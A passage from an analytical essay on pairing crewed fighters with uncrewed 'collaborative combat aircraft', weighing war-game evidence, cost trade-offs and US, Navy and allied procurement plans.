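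Clark would instead separate the people from the machines. Uncrewed aircraft could fly ahead in a group and report what they find to crewed aircraft that do not join them. In another version, uncrewed weapons would guard a declared exclusion zone that contained no friendly forces, like a minefield. Both ideas reduce the danger to pilots, but without a pilot nearby, the machines need either a good long-distance link or much more authority to act when they are cut off. The one clear success he found for teaming was decoys that a ship or aircraft releases to draw missiles away. A decoy needs few orders once launched, so it would also work well under jamming.

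Clark's account is the best public evidence against the mixed force, but it is one participant's spoken summary of a game about the whole Navy, ships as well as aircraft, and it mixes the players' findings with his own opinions. The rules of a war game also set radar range and how well a drone can identify a target in advance, and changing those assumptions may change the result more than changing the tactics.

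Earlier games at the Mitchell Institute had pointed the other way. *Battle sim declares war on China ... guess who wins?* (Makichuk), a newspaper column that relies on a report by Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes three teams that played the American side and could request different types of CCA. Some cost more than $40 million each and had long range, stealth and six missiles, while others cost less than $15 million and had far fewer weapons. The teams hardly used the expensive ones in the first days because they didn't want to lose them. Large numbers of CCAs made China fire many missiles and caused useful confusion.

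As a rough calculation, $600 million buys either 15 expensive aircraft at $40 million each or 40 cheap ones at $15 million each. The 15 expensive aircraft carry 90 missiles between them. If each cheap aircraft carries two, the 40 carry 80, almost as many, but the enemy has to shoot down 40 aircraft instead of 15 to stop all the missiles.

In both these games and Clark's, cheap, numerous uncrewed aircraft were useful at the front, where an enemy wastes missiles on them. The two differ over whether a pilot should fly nearby, a narrower disagreement than Clark's description of teaming as a "dumb idea" suggests. The Mitchell Institute had an interest in a strong role for the Air Force, and one participant who recommended simpler CCAs worked for General Atomics, which makes them. Browne and colleagues cite the same games as an example of analysis that assumes more aircraft will help even if their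 autonomy is basic. It would be more useful to repeat the same battle with different levels of link quality and software capability, and report the levels at which players stopped wanting the wingmen.

### What air forces are buying

The US Air Force has chosen the mixed force while keeping nearly all its crewed aircraft. In June 2026 it signed production contracts for the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls them "semi-autonomous" and gives a target of more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September the service named them Vengeance and Fury (Stassis 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*) and raised its plans to at least 500 by 2032. Going from 150 at the end of 2030 to 500 at the end of 2032 would take 175 a year, nearly three times the number of crewed fighters in the fiscal 2027 request.

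Six companies can compete over six years to supply the mission autonomy software, and three of them have production options. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier for the first CCAs by summer 2027, and will pay the full licence fee only if pilots find the software useful in combat. This arrangement is good for dealing with jamming because the service can buy a wingman with a low D now and improve it later without replacing the jet. But the Air Force committed to building the aircraft before anyone could know how much they would be worth when cut off, although Browne and colleagues had asked for proof first.

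Remote control will remain in use too. The Air Force also wants 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

The Air Force says it needs 1,509 fighters in combat units by 2035, all of them crewed. This number assumes medium risk, meaning its forces would probably achieve their goals but might be strained in a long war. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Sets 1,509-Fighter Requirement for 2035* puts the number for low risk at 1,723, up from 1,558 a year earlier. The 1,509 figure excludes the 500 planned CCAs. If both plans succeed, there will be about one CCA for every three crewed fighters, far fewer than the two per fighter in some earlier plans. The F-47 is also crewed. The Air Force has planned to buy at least 185, roughly one for each F-22 they replace, and the first may fly as early as 2028.

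This seems inconsistent with the Air Force's other statements. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink has said CCAs will handle many of the missions crewed fighters fly today. But Lieutenant General David Tabor, who is in charge of the service's plans, told reporters in October that CCAs don't yet change the number of fighters it needs, although they could in later reports, according to Military Times. Both statements can be true if the crewed fighters will be busy with other missions, or if the service doesn't trust CCAs enough to count on them. A later report that cut the number of crewed fighters because of CCAs would be much better evidence that they are replacing pilots than a forecast about the last pilot.

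The Navy is moving in the same direction more slowly. The F/A-XX is a crewed fighter, and Naval News' *U.S. Navy’s F/A-XX 6th Generation Fighter Gets Funding Boost* reports that its pilots should work closely with uncrewed aircraft under "man-on-the-loop" control. UA.News' *US Navy may pair CCA drones with F-35C fighters* reports that William Toti, the acting under secretary of the Navy, told senators the service might pair CCAs with its F-35Cs before the new fighter arrives. He admitted that the Navy is behind the Air Force and the Marine Corps. Carriers have little room for extra jets, so the Navy may have to give up some crewed aircraft to make space, a choice the Air Force has so far avoided.

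Other countries have made similar choices. Australia intends its Ghost Bat to support crewed aircraft. Turkey is developing the uncrewed Kızılelma alongside a crewed stealth fighter, the KAAN. China displayed several uncrewed combat jets at a parade in September 2025 while it was testing the J-36 and J-50. France, Germany and Spain began a joint project to combine a crewed fighter with uncrewed aircraft, and Britain, Italy and Japan began another. Industrial disputes have troubled the first project for years, so its plans are weak evidence of what will fly.

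None of these governments has publicly committed to relying on fighters that work entirely without pilots for its air defence. Their agreement doesn't prove that a mixed force is best, because they face similar industrial pressures and watch one another closely. But a mixed force is a reasonable choice while D is uncertain. A country that keeps its pilots can still buy more autonomous aircraft if tests under jamming go well. If it gave them up too early, it would need many years to train new ones. While it waits, though, it keeps paying for expensive crewed jets and sending people in them, for longer than it may need to.
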